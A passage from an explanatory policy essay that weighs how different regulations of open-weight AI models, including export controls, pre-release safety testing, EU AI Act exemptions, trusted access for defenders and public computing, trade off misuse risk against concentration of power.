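The pattern is clearest for Nvidia. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they have similar businesses but reacted to the letter differently. Signing an open letter commits a company to little, so what companies release is better evidence of their views. Z.ai also gains from publishing, because free weights advertise its paid service, and it promoted GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" for defenders. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests by people with no commercial stake in the results.

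In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, and her co-authors distinguish wider use of AI from wider participation in its development, wider sharing of its profits and wider control over decisions about it. Publishing a model's weights helps most with use and development, but it does not give the public a say in which models companies train or whether they release them.

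In another 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers should then look for other ways to share the models' benefits and control over them. Seger also co-authored Casper and colleagues' paper, which accepts that open weights can decentralise power. Holding both views is useful because it separates the problem of misuse from that of concentrated power. A company that keeps a dangerous model private reduces the risk of misuse but still holds power that nobody else has agreed to give it.

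### Policy options compared

Most proposals reduce one of these problems at the expense of the other.

| Option | Likely effect on misuse | Likely effect on concentration | Legal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on American companies using Chinese models | Very small reduction | Increase | Officials were reportedly considering it in July 2026 |
| Export controls on chips | Delays strong foreign models | Increase | In force against China since 2022 |
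| Export controls on hosted models | Small reduction if similar models remain available | Mixed | Applied to two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Safety tests before release | Reduction if a bad result can stop a release | Small increase if weaker models are exempt | Required in the EU for the most powerful models, voluntary in the US as of August 2026 |
| EU exemptions for open-source models | Little change | Small reduction | In force, but not for the most powerful models |
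| Trusted access for defenders | Reduction while the lag lasts | Increase | Company policy, not law |
| Public computing power | Depends on supervision | Reduction | Depends on public funding |

A ban on Chinese models is the least justified option. It would mainly affect people who obey the law, including defenders in Hugging Face's position, and leave them with weaker open-weight models. A ban could still make sense for weapons or classified networks, where the concern is hidden flaws rather than misuse.

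Export controls work only where a government can control access. Chips are physical goods from a few manufacturers, but people still smuggle them. Gomes cites an American case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. Published weights are much harder to control because anyone can copy them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help at the right points in the supply chain.

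The order that interrupted Claude Fable 5 in June shows how blunt controls on hosted models can be. The US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models. Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same capability, and The Next Web points out that supporters of open weights make much the same argument against restricting those weights.

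Safety tests before release are the most promising way to reduce misuse, because they distinguish between dangerous and harmless models. However, Zhang cites the researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers of open-weight models should also examine modified versions, as OpenAI did, and this is expensive. A $1 million test would add less than 1% to a development cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, but about 17% to the $6 million that Kapoor and colleagues estimate for training Meta's Llama 2 models. Exempting weaker models, as Amodei and others propose, would spare most small developers this expense.

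American rules leave a large gap. The Next Web reported in August that a voluntary White House scheme reviewed some closed models for cyber risk but did not cover open ones. California requires leading developers to publish how they manage risk, but does not require their models to pass a test. Neither measure would have made Z.ai withhold GLM-5.3. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

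The European Union's AI Act treats small and large open models differently. A developer who releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip some documentation, but must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test the model and reduce serious risks.

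This threshold suits nonprofit projects. Marin's planned run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations is a quarter of the limit. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so by the rule of six operations per weight per token, it would pass the limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Marin plans to train a much smaller model on 18 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is very probably above the threshold.

Gomes identifies a gap in the rules. People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the change is substantial, but removing safeguards takes very little computation, so the most dangerous changes can fall below the threshold.

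Trusted access gives defenders a head start without giving attackers the same model. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders, and Anthropic has a similar scheme with three. The head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and until then a few companies decide who counts as a defender. The companies could reduce this drawback by approving small projects before an emergency and letting an independent body hear appeals.

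Publication cannot transfer computing power, and public computing programmes are the only option in the table that directly addresses this. The United States began a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024, and the EU is equipping public supercomputers for AI companies and researchers. Such programmes need not increase misuse, because the operator can check who is using the machines and for what. But they take years to build, and a publicly funded developer would face the same decision as Z.ai once its model was ready.

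Gomes wants to move some control into the hardware. Chips would record or verify what they run, so people could share weights widely while inspectors checked for dangerous uses. In principle, this could limit misuse without leaving a few companies in control of the models. However, the system would not cover chips already in use, and Gomes acknowledges the threat to civil liberties. Whoever controlled the checks would also gain a new kind of power over everyone who uses AI, so he proposes an international institution like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.
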